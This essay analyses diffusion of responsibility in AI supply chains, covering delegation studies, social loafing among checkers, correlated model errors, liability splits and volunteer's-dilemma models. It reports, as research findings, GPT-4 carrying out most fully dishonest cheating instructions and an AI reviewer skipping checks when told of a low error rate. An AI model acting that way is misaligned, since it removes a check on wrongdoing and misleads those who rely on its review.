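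Low expectations of others also have opposite effects in the two cases. In the mouse experiment, a person who expects others to give in has less reason to hold out. But a person who expects others to be careless about checking has more reason to check, because nobody else is likely to catch the fault. If the retailer thinks the model company and the software company each have a 30% chance of catching the age fault, independently of each other, there is a 49% chance that both will miss it. If it thinks each has an 80% chance, that falls to 4%, and its own check looks like a waste of money. Firms therefore have more reason to sell bad tools when they are cynical about others, and are more inclined to skip checks when they trust others too much.

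Falk and colleagues' results are good evidence for the first danger. They don't show that firms will neglect checks, though people often call both problems diffusion of responsibility.

### Giving the order to a machine

A person who delegates to software doesn't need to find someone willing to do the job, and may not need to say what the job is. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether this encourages cheating. Participants observed ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a program report for them.

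| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Personally | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example reports for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12 to 16% |

These figures come from two studies with about 1,400 participants in total. In the first, the researchers assigned people to a method. In the second, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same as in the first study. The whole project included 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research.

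Cheating became more common as the instructions became vaguer. Someone who writes a rule has to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six after a two. Someone who sets the dial can ask for profit without specifying the false reports the program then makes. Turning a dial partway towards profit is also a less definite lie than reporting a false number, so the figures at the two ends of the table don't measure exactly the same thing. Changing the dial's labels made little difference.

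A hiring manager who would never write "reject anyone over 55" might readily tell a tool to minimise wage costs, with much the same effect on experienced applicants. But the manager may not have thought about older applicants, whereas the participants in the die task knew that they would gain from cheating. The experiment shows that people will let a machine do wrong for them when they need not give the instruction explicitly, but not that they overlook faults they never wanted.

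The vague interface seems to matter more than whether the delegate is a machine or a person. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they were not significantly more likely to ask this of a language model than of a person. In a second task, about reporting taxable income, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average, slightly less than the 85.0% they wanted people to declare.

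The bigger difference was in how often the delegates complied. In the die task, people carried out 42% of the fully dishonest instructions, although they could lose a bonus by refusing, while the language model GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. Replacing a human delegate with a compliant machine can therefore remove a check on the person giving the orders. About 15% of the instructions in the die task were fully dishonest, so at those rates of compliance, roughly 6% of all instructions would lead to full cheating with human delegates and 14% with GPT-4.

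Köbis and colleagues found similar compliance in three other models from 2024. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance most, but whoever writes the ban has to foresee the particular kind of cheating. All four models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to what current systems would do.

### Moral choices and AI

People may also delegate to AI when they have nothing to gain financially. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked participants to choose between two real donations, one to buy a mosquito net for one child and the other to buy vitamin A supplements for seven. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it to either an AI or another participant, depending on their group.

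In the first study, of 800 people, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, of about 4,800 people from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Those who delegated rated their own responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than those who didn't, and the gap was 0.24 points wider with an AI than with a person. People who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate, so this doesn't prove that delegating made them feel less responsible.

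Several results fit poorly with the idea that people delegate to avoid responsibility. Presenting the choice as which donation to destroy should have made it more unpleasant, but it did not significantly increase delegation. Making the donations real instead of hypothetical did not significantly increase delegation either, when Hüholt and Szech combined the results for AI and human delegates. Real donations increased delegation to AI from 25.9% to 29.7%, but reduced delegation to people from 20.7% to 15.9%. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to an AI gave as a reason that it would decide better, and only 19% mentioned responsibility.

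Hüholt and Szech suspect that the praise for AI is partly an excuse. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Participants who could delegate only to a person gave AI the same rating in both cases. The difference is small but hard to explain if people were simply stating what they already believed about AI.

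In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman found a similar pattern when money was at stake. About 35% of participants dividing $10 with a stranger chose to involve ChatGPT, although this took much longer, and they gave the stranger less than the other participants did. Generous people were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that the option simply attracted selfish people.

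Outsiders may not accept that delegating a decision to a machine makes a person less responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants considered an unfair division of money less acceptable when a machine made it on someone's behalf than when a human did. However, Hüholt and Szech cite an earlier experiment in which people who delegated a task that went badly received less punishment if they had delegated it to a machine.

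Who carries out the act may explain some of the disagreement. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a human and an AI swapped roles in a story about hacking. Participants put more blame on whichever one carried out the hack, human or AI, when it had moderate freedom. This resembles the result in Zurich, where the losers mainly punished whoever made the final choice.

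The age fault is different because nobody intended it. In *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?*, Merz and Terrucha compared punishment for human and AI decision-makers, and their preliminary results show no significant difference when the outcome was unintended. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes mixed findings about cars, with one study finding less blame for automated drivers than for human ones and another finding more. A retailer might still buy a screening tool hoping the tool will be blamed for rejecting older applicants, but it can't count on that.

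## Whether a second checker catches more errors

A retailer that trusts its software company to test a hiring tool may test the tool less carefully itself. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. In early experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope in a group. Psychologists have also measured social loafing in simulated control rooms and inspection jobs by counting how often people check a machine's work and how many faults they find.

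A second checker would be very useful if nobody slackened. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of checkers who each find 70% of faults. A second one, working independently, would find 70% of the faults the first missed, bringing the total to 91%, and a third would bring it to 97.3%. Real checkers may find fewer faults than this because they try less hard when they know about each other, or because they tend to miss the same faults.

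### Two people watching one machine

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) gave 36 people three jobs to do at once in a simulated chemical plant. One job was to watch an automated system that reported on the state of a reaction chamber 144 times. Participants could check each report by opening two readings. Half believed they alone were watching the system. The other half believed a partner at the next workstation was watching it too, and that only the pair's combined result would count.

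Participants with a partner fully checked an average of 84.6 reports (59%), compared with 112.3 (78%) for those working alone. Between them, the two partners checked 125 reports (87%). This was not significantly more than one person checked alone, though an experiment this small could easily miss a real advantage of nine percentage points.

Partners' checks overlapped slightly less than chance would predict. Two people who each check 59% of the reports independently would cover 83% between them, slightly less than these pairs did. The pairs fell short because each person checked fewer reports than lone participants did. Two people checking at the lone participants' rate would have covered 95%. Lone participants also checked slightly more as the 48-minute session went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less. Nobody knows whether this gap would keep growing for a recruiter who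 uses the same tool for a year.

The automated system in that experiment never failed, so there were no faults to miss. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) used a system that did fail. Each person in a pair found 25% fewer failures than someone working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. But when people in pairs expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs then had an advantage over one person. The prospect of individual feedback also reduced loafing in an earlier experiment, reported in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*.

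Whether a pair beats one person depends on how good one person is. Suppose a lone checker finds a share $p$ of faults, and each member of a pair finds 25% fewer, or $0.75p$. If the two work independently, the pair does better when

$$1-(1-0.75p)^2 > p.$$

Multiplying out the left side gives $1.5p-0.5625p^2$, so the condition becomes

$$p < \frac{0.5}{0.5625} \approx 0.89.$$

Two people who would each find 70% of faults alone find 77% together, despite the loafing. If each would find 95% alone, the pair finds only 92%, and the employer would do better with one person. If working together halves each person's detection rate, the pair always finds fewer faults than one person working alone.

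Pairs in the 2018 experiment caught no more failures than lone monitors, even though each member caught only 25% fewer. Lone monitors may already have been catching about nine failures in ten. If not, partners may have tended to miss the same failures, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest gain.

Adding more checkers can reduce the number of errors caught if each newcomer makes everyone less careful. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which, with a loss of about 15% per added person, crews of two or three do better than one operator but larger crews eventually do worse. For example, if a lone checker finds 90% of faults and each extra person lowers everyone's detection rate by 15 percentage points, two or three people together find about 94%, four find 91% and five find 83%.

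Individual feedback is hard to give when faults are rare, because most checkers will have nothing to find. Airports deal with this by inserting fake threats into the X-ray images of bags. An employer could add a few deliberately mis-scored CVs to a recruiter's queue and tell her afterwards how many she caught.

### Checking after someone else

Partners in the control room worked at the same time, but in a supply chain the software company usually tests the tool first. The retailer then decides how carefully to test it again, often already knowing the software company's results.

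In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half received boards that a robotic arm had supposedly already inspected and marked. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five, compared with 4.23 for students inspecting alone.

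The two groups spent about the same time searching, covered about as much of each board and felt equally responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot paid less attention to what they looked at. The comparison rests on only five defects, so the size of the drop in detection is uncertain. But if the explanation is right, an employer can't tell whether a recruiter is checking files properly from how long she spends on each one.

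The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left its correct marks in place, the robot and a student together found about 98% of the defects, compared with about 80% for a student alone. The combined inspection caught far more even though each student was less alert, mainly because the robot missed so few. But loafing still let through 1.7 defects per student instead of 0.8.

Cymek's 2024 study tested whether seeing the first person's findings affects the second person's check. Participants searched simulated mammograms for rare hidden letters. In one experiment, with 60 participants, the second inspection was blinded, so second inspectors could not see the first result. In the other, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from a partner, but Cymek had scripted the marks to be perfect for the first three quarters of the session and to miss every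 letter in the last quarter.

| Average result | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blinded: targets found, out of 9 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Marks visible: targets found, out of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| Marks visible: seconds spent per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |

Inspectors in the blinded experiment did not loaf when they worked in pairs. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for lone inspectors. Two independent inspectors, each with a 40% hit rate, would together have found about 64%.

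When marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Part of the gap may therefore come from first inspectors trying harder because they knew a colleague would see their work. Pairs still found 67% of the targets, but their members never exchanged images, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. The 67% measures what two searches cover together, and the experiment did not test how well a second person corrects a real partner's mistakes.

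The break-even calculation helps explain why pairs gained so much here and so little in the control room. A lone inspector found only about 40% of the letters, far below the 89% at which a second person stops being worthwhile. Workload may also matter. Cymek describes two earlier experiments in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other jobs. Second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results checked substantially less, but the teams still found more defects than people working alone. A recruiter with forty vacancies to fill is probably closer to that situation than to someone reading mammograms undisturbed.

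The extra detections came with extra false alarms. In the blinded experiment, pairs wrongly marked 3.0 spots over the whole session and lone inspectors 1.6. When second inspectors could see their partners' marks, the figures were 4.3 and 1.6, but second inspectors added only 0.4 of these false marks. They seem to have been reluctant to add to their partners' marks, even though their job was to find what their partners had missed.

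Checking together may work less well than checking independently. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains, and they were more accurate when they checked independently. Silver and colleagues argue that close cooperation may strengthen people's sense of agency, but this would not necessarily help them find more faults. There is little evidence on double-checking outside hospitals. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) searched six databases for quantitative studies and found only nine.

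A second checker's effort also depends on how reliable she thinks the first one is. Cymek describes a document-checking study in which people spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague had reviewed the text, but not after a less reliable one. That would be sensible if people judged reliability correctly, but they may not. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) found that HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow an AI system's advice whether or not its makers had designed it to be fair.

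AI reviewers can also check too little when they are told to expect few errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 review financial briefs written by a smaller model, with a wrong figure planted in 30% of them. The reviewer could look up every figure in the companies' official filings. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than it had before, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

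The reviewer's instructions set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error, and at a 3% error rate those penalties made a full check not worthwhile. The reviewer was therefore not loafing in the psychologists' sense. Every time it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the error, whereas the students working after the robot apparently looked at errors and missed them. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. A vendor that exaggerates its tool's accuracy could therefore cause a customer's reviewer to stop checking, even if the reviewer follows its instructions perfectly.

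### Telling people who is responsible

An employer can also try to change how carefully people check by telling them who will answer for mistakes. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned licensed physicians to four ways of allocating responsibility and analysed results from 96 physicians, 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw ChatGPT's diagnoses, and could change their own where the two disagreed. The last column of the table shows the gap between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

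| Who was responsible | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No statement (control group) | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| The physician, fully | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| The physician and the AI's developers, equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Making physicians fully responsible had no measurable effect. Those who shared responsibility equally with the developers got fewer diagnoses right than the control group, although chance could explain that difference (p = 0.07). They were also more overconfident than the control group, and chance is a less likely explanation for that (p < 0.001). The reminder group did significantly better than the control group on both measures.

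Physicians' first diagnoses, made before they saw the AI's advice, did not differ significantly between groups, so the differences arose in how they used the advice. The equal-responsibility and reminder groups changed their diagnoses at similar rates, but the reminder group ended up 22 percentage points more accurate. Its members seem to have been better at telling when the AI was right.

Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible anyone felt, so they can't show that diffusion of responsibility caused the poor results under equal sharing. The reminder may have helped simply by making physicians pause, and they might learn to ignore it if it appeared many times a day. Still, a clause that splits responsibility for a hiring tool equally between vendor and employer resembles the arrangement that did worst in this trial. Full responsibility did not help either, and the control-room experiments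 suggest a reason. People there checked more when they expected someone to look at their individual results, which is more concrete than a statement about who is accountable.

A person who feels less responsible can also make better decisions. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six available or greyed out those it rated unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject all of them. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

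People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six, who all felt about equally responsible. All groups held the developer about equally responsible, so the one-option group did not shift the blame there. Its answers therefore add up to less responsibility in total, which is what the word "diffusion" suggests.

Yet the one-option group also made the most accurate decisions in the first nine emergencies, which was almost inevitable because the AI always left the correct action available. The experiment shows that restricting operators can improve results when the system is right. The usual reason for legally requiring human oversight is to catch the system's errors, but the experiment did not test whether operators would do this. People with one option rejected it in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Accepting it was sensible with an AI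 that was nearly always right, but doing so might become a habit.

### Checkers who miss the same things

The reminder in the medical trial could appear only when the physician and the AI disagreed, so if both made the same mistake, the software moved on to the next case. Two checkers with the same blind spot will miss the same errors, however hard they try.

The effect is easy to calculate for two checkers. Suppose each finds a share $p$ of faults, and let $\varphi$ be the correlation between their results, which is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same faults. Together they find

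$$1-(1-p)^2-\varphi\,p(1-p).$$

The last term is the loss from overlap. With $p=0.7$ and $\varphi=1$, this loss reduces the total from 91% to 70%, the same as with one checker.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation in AI systems. Nine language models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent checkers. For $k$ checkers with average correlation $\bar\varphi$, it is

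$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39} \approx 2.2.$$

However many models with this correlation someone adds, the number can never exceed $1/0.39$, or about 2.6.

Kohli's formula is designed for panels that vote. In a supply chain, one party that notices a fault may be enough, so the more relevant figure is how often all nine models were wrong together, which was on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. With error rates of 28% to 36%, the models would almost never have all been wrong together if their errors had been independent. Two independent models with the average error rate would both be wrong on about 105 pairs, and three on about 34, so by this measure too, the nine models were equivalent to between two and three independent ones. Kohli found that the difficulty of some pairs explained only a small part of the overlap.

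Loafing and overlap can together cancel the benefit of a second checker. The table is for two checkers who would each find 70% of faults alone, with the 25% loss from the 2018 experiment and Kohli's correlation of 0.39 applied. It is only an illustration, because the two figures come from very different tasks.

| Effort | Unrelated misses | Correlation of 0.39 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as when alone | 91% | 83% |
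| Each finds 25% fewer faults | 77% | 68% |

Neither problem alone makes the pair worse than one person, but when both occur, the pair finds 68% of the errors and one person finds 70%.

Parties in an AI supply chain may miss the same faults because they rely on the same tests. If the software company tests its tool only on made-up CVs of people in their thirties, and the retailer reuses those CVs, neither will find the age fault. The parties may also rely on models trained on much the same data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar designs and similar training on human feedback as causes. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, though, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

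A second checker is more likely to repeat the first one's errors if both use the same base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question with three wrong answers wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a separate comparison of 349 models, those from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so replacing a checker with a better model may make it less independent.

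Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in hiring. They had twenty models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions and counted differences from human ratings as errors. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. Judging a CV is subjective, so part of the overlap may come from quirks of the human raters rather than mistakes by the models.

Using one AI system to test another can hide the faults they share. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade other models' answers, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself. It therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. If the software company grades its hiring tool with the model on which the tool runs, the grader may also favour short careers and recent qualifications, and so treat the age fault as good judgement.

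The retailer can make its check less redundant by using evidence the software company never had. Comparing the ages of the people it rejected and the people it invited to interview could reveal the fault even after the tool had passed all the software company's tests. Hiring an outside auditor would probably add much less if the auditor's software runs on the same model and the auditor tests the tool with the same made-up CVs.

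## Who pays when harm gets through

In the inspection experiments, somebody had already decided that a check was worth doing, but a firm can decide not to pay for one. Whether it pays depends largely on its exposure, the share of the loss from a harm that it expects to bear.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a fault in the retailer's hiring tool has a 10% chance of causing a loss of €1,000,000, mostly in compensation and legal fees. A test costs €30,000 and finds 70% of faults in time to repair them, which cuts the expected loss from €100,000 to €30,000. A single firm that built, deployed and ran the tool would pay for the test, because the €70,000 reduction is more than the test costs.

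If the model company, the software company and the retailer split any loss equally, the test is worth only about €23,300 to each of them. Whichever firm orders it pays the full €30,000, so none of them does, and together they miss a net gain of €40,000.

A firm will pay for the test by itself if it bears at least 30,000/70,000, or about 43%, of the loss. How the firms divide the loss can therefore matter more than how many firms there are.

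| How the loss falls | Value of the test to the most exposed firm | Does anyone have reason to test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One owner bears all of it | €70,000 | Yes |
| Two firms bear half each | €35,000 | Yes |
| Three firms bear a third each | €23,300 | No |
| Three firms bear 50%, 30% and 20% | €35,000 | Yes, the first firm |
| Three firms each lose the full €1,000,000 | €70,000 | Yes, but each would rather another firm paid |

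Part of the loss can also fall on people outside the chain. An older applicant whom the tool rejects loses a chance of a job, and she will probably never learn why. If the firms face claims for only a quarter of the harm, the test is worth €17,500 even to a single owner, who won't buy it either. Exposure can therefore fall below 43% even when the work isn't divided among firms.

### Shares that add up to 100%

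A contract that puts half the loss on the software company solves the problem when one test is enough, but not when several firms must each run a test. Suppose each of the three firms is the only one able to run a particular test, each test guards against a different fault, and the costs and benefits of each are as before. After a loss, nobody can tell which firm skipped its test, so the contract can only divide losses by fixed percentages. Each firm would have to bear 43% of every loss for its own test to be worth running. Those shares add up to 129%, so no fixed division gives all three firms enough reason to test.

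The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. If outsiders see only a team's joint result, and the members divide exactly that result among themselves, no division gives every member enough reason to make the right effort. His remedy is to bring in an outsider, so that the members' shares no longer have to add up to the whole. In the example, each firm could owe 43% of any loss. For a loss of €1,000,000, the firms would owe about €1,286,000 in total, and the extra €286,000 would go to a regulator as a fine. The firms would then have a strong reason to hide losses from the regulator.

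In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987), Steven Shavell considers a similar question about people and firms that might injure others. These potential injurers take too little care if they expect to pay for less than the harm they cause, either because victims may not sue or because the injurers can't afford to pay. If the software company is a start-up with €200,000 in assets, it can lose no more than that, so the test is worth at most €14,000 to it.

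Shavell also shows that a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, can succeed where a fixed split fails. If the other firms have taken reasonable care and a court would expect the software company to run the test, the company would bear the whole loss by skipping it, so it will spend the €30,000. For this to work, a court must be able to establish afterwards who tested what and decide what counts as reasonable testing of a new kind of product. Rules on joint liability and contracts in which one firm promises to cover another's losses can change these incentives again.

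### Waiting for someone else to test

Now suppose a scandal would cost each of the three firms €1,000,000 in lost business. The first test is worth €70,000 to each firm. A second, independent test would find 70% of the faults the first missed, reducing each firm's expected loss by another €21,000. If the two tests' errors overlapped as much as Kohli found language models' errors do, the reduction would be only about €12,800. Both amounts are less than the €30,000 a test costs, so each firm wants exactly one test and would like another firm to pay for it.

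Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled this kind of situation as a game and linked it to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had studied. Each of $n$ players decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to pay a cost $c$. If at least one pays, everyone receives a benefit $b$ larger than $c$. If nobody pays, everyone receives nothing.

A player who is sure that someone else will act should do nothing, and a player who is sure that nobody else will should act. If the players are alike and can't communicate, the natural prediction is that each acts with some probability $p$, at which acting and waiting are equally attractive. Acting yields $b-c$ for certain. Waiting yields $b$ unless all $n-1$ others also wait. The two are equal when

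$$b-c = b\left(1-(1-p)^{n-1}\right), \quad \text{which gives} \quad (1-p)^{n-1}=\frac{c}{b}.$$

Each player therefore waits with probability $1-p=(c/b)^{1/(n-1)}$, and the chance that all $n$ of them wait is

$$(1-p)^n=\left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}.$$

If a test cost €20,000 and always found the fault, it would save each firm an expected €100,000, and $c/b$ would be 0.2.

| Number of firms | Chance that a given firm tests | Chance that nobody tests |
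| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | Close to 20% |

The more firms that could test, the more likely it is that nobody does. However many firms there are, each must face a 20% chance that all the others wait, because otherwise it would have a clear reason to test or to wait. The chance that nobody tests is that 20% multiplied by the chance that the firm itself waits, and a firm is more likely to wait when there are more firms. *Let George Do It* quotes a similar claim made by the economist Mancur Olson in 1965, that larger groups are less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of any collective good.

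Each firm gets $b-c$ on average, the same as if it always tested, so the firms gain nothing by waiting for one another to test.

The original test, which misses 30% of faults, changes the result slightly. If the firms' tests miss faults independently, a firm is indifferent when €70,000, multiplied by the chance that the fault survives the other firms' tests, equals €30,000:

$$70{,}000\,(1-0.7p)^{n-1}=30{,}000.$$

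The chance that the fault gets past everyone is then $(3/7)^{n/(n-1)}$, or 18% with two firms, 28% with three and 32% with four. A single owner would buy one test and miss the fault 30% of the time. Three fully exposed firms therefore miss it slightly less often than a single owner, although each tests only about half the time, but they spend more, about €44,000 on average.

These figures apply to firms that can't coordinate. The game also has stable outcomes in which one firm always tests and the others never do. Firms with a contract can choose one of these outcomes by naming the firm that will test.

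### Volunteers in the laboratory

People often volunteer more than the equation predicts, especially in large groups. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once for real money. The benefit was €10 and the cost was either €5 or €8. The table compares the results at the €5 cost with the values from Diekmann's formula.

| Group size | People who volunteer: predicted | Actual | Groups with a volunteer: predicted | Actual |
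| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 65% | 67% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 52% | 6 of 6 |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 51% | 1 of 1 |
| 103 | 0.7% | 21% | 50% | 1 of 1 |

At the higher cost, 41% of the groups of three had a volunteer, compared with a predicted 28%, and every larger group had at least one. The large groups wasted some money. In the group of 103, about twenty people each paid €5 when one payment would have been enough. But a supply chain usually has three or four parties, and at the lower cost a third of the groups of that size had no volunteer, almost exactly as predicted.

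When people play repeatedly, groups still do better than the theory predicts. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer, the opposite of the prediction. The paper could explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices. If each of twelve people has a small chance of volunteering regardless of the expected payoff, somebody probably will.

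Another explanation is that people differ in their willingness to act. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, adds players who would never act because acting would leave them worse off. A person alone then fails to act if unwilling, while a group fails to act only if all its members are unwilling or the willing ones wait for one another.

In an experiment, Campos-Mercade gave one, two or three people €10 each and let each pay €3 to make sure that someone with nothing received €5. After seeing who paid when alone, the experimenter put mostly willing people in one pool and mostly unwilling people in another, and told them so. Willing people paid less often if they knew that most of the others were willing too. Recipients did better with one potential helper than with two or three in the mostly willing pool, but worse in the mostly unwilling pool.

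Campos-Mercade found the same pattern in 80 of the studies that Fischer and colleagues had collected on bystanders. In 48 of them the victim was more likely to get help from a group, and in 32 from one person alone. A lone bystander became the better prospect for the victim when more than about 80% of people would help if they were alone. In the model, with three parties and $c/b=0.2$, that threshold is 91%, because when enough of the three parties are willing, they produce at least one test 91% of the time. Dividing responsibility is therefore most dangerous where a single owner would almost certainly have checked.

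*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reports another experiment, in which a "victim" lost money until somebody paid to stop the loss. Most people who were the only possible helper paid at once. With two potential helpers, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer. Victims nevertheless got help sooner and more often from larger groups. About 30% of participants never helped, and a larger group was less likely to consist entirely of such people.

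In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) found that team size had no effect on volunteering. They hired more than 2,000 people through an online job platform to rate user comments for hate speech. After 30 comments, each worker could volunteer to rate 30 more. If at least one team member volunteered, everyone on the team received €0.90. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members, although 93% could recall their team's size.

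Enjoyment of the task doesn't fully explain this, since fewer workers volunteered when there was no pay for it, and more did when their bonus depended only on their own decision. But when Hillenbrand and colleagues told other workers that the extra ratings served no purpose beyond the money, team size mattered again. Workers who thought a colleague would volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, the reverse of what the game predicts. A compliance team that believes in its work may behave in the same way, while a finance department that sees an audit purely as an expense probably behaves more like the players in Diekmann's model.

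### Firms that buy from one another

The firms in the worked example only share a loss, but real firms in a chain also trade with each other. A firm that pays for no accidents may therefore still lose money if its product causes them, because its customers will pay less for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm can add its own safety training before the firms compete for customers. Only the competing firms are directly harmed by accidents, through fines or damage to their reputations. More training makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns.

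Each firm in this model has a target level of safety and adds whatever the supplier's work lacks. If the target is 100 units and the supplier's training is worth 30 to the firm, the firm adds 70. As long as firms are still making up the shortfall, the final product is just as safe with a careless supplier. But safety costs more, because every firm pays for work that the supplier could have done once for all of them.

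The supplier may invest too little because it does its training before the bargaining and then receives only part of the gain. Suppose it charges a subscription and has the same bargaining power as its customers, so it gets half of the gain. Let $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describe how well its general training carries over to the firms' particular tasks. As long as the firms still add training of their own, the supplier does a fraction $0.5^{1/(1-\rho)}$ of the training that would maximise the industry's total profit. This fraction is a quarter if $\rho$ is 0.5.

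The competing firms, by contrast, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. A safer tool lowers a firm's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals, whose losses it doesn't count. With three firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a firm gains about 1.67 times as much from lowering its own costs as the industry does. With the same numbers, the firms still invest less than would maximise the combined gains of firms and customers, even before counting any harm that accidents do to customers or anyone else. More competitors can also reduce each firm's investment, because each has less profit to protect.

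In Tsoy's model, a supplier's return on safety grows with the number of firms it serves, and the supplier can do so much safety work that those firms add none. In the worked example, if twenty employers use the software company's tool and the same fault threatens each with a €1,000,000 loss, one €30,000 test saves €1,400,000 in expected losses. The software company would run the test even if it bore only a little over 2% of each loss. An employer that built its own tool could weigh the same cost only against its own loss. This gives good reason to expect some chains to check more than a single owner would, at least for faults that every customer shares. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a fault that depends on one retailer's cut-off.

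Tsoy extends the model by making the supplier liable for part of the cost of accidents. If this only shifts existing liability from the firms to the supplier, safety stays the same and the supplier's fees rise. In the worked example, by contrast, splitting the loss three ways stopped anyone from testing. The results differ because Tsoy's extension lets the supplier and each firm bargain over the firm's safety work as well as the fee. If a contract can specify the checking and the parties can verify it, how they split the loss matters much less, but Holmström's problem arises when either condition fails.

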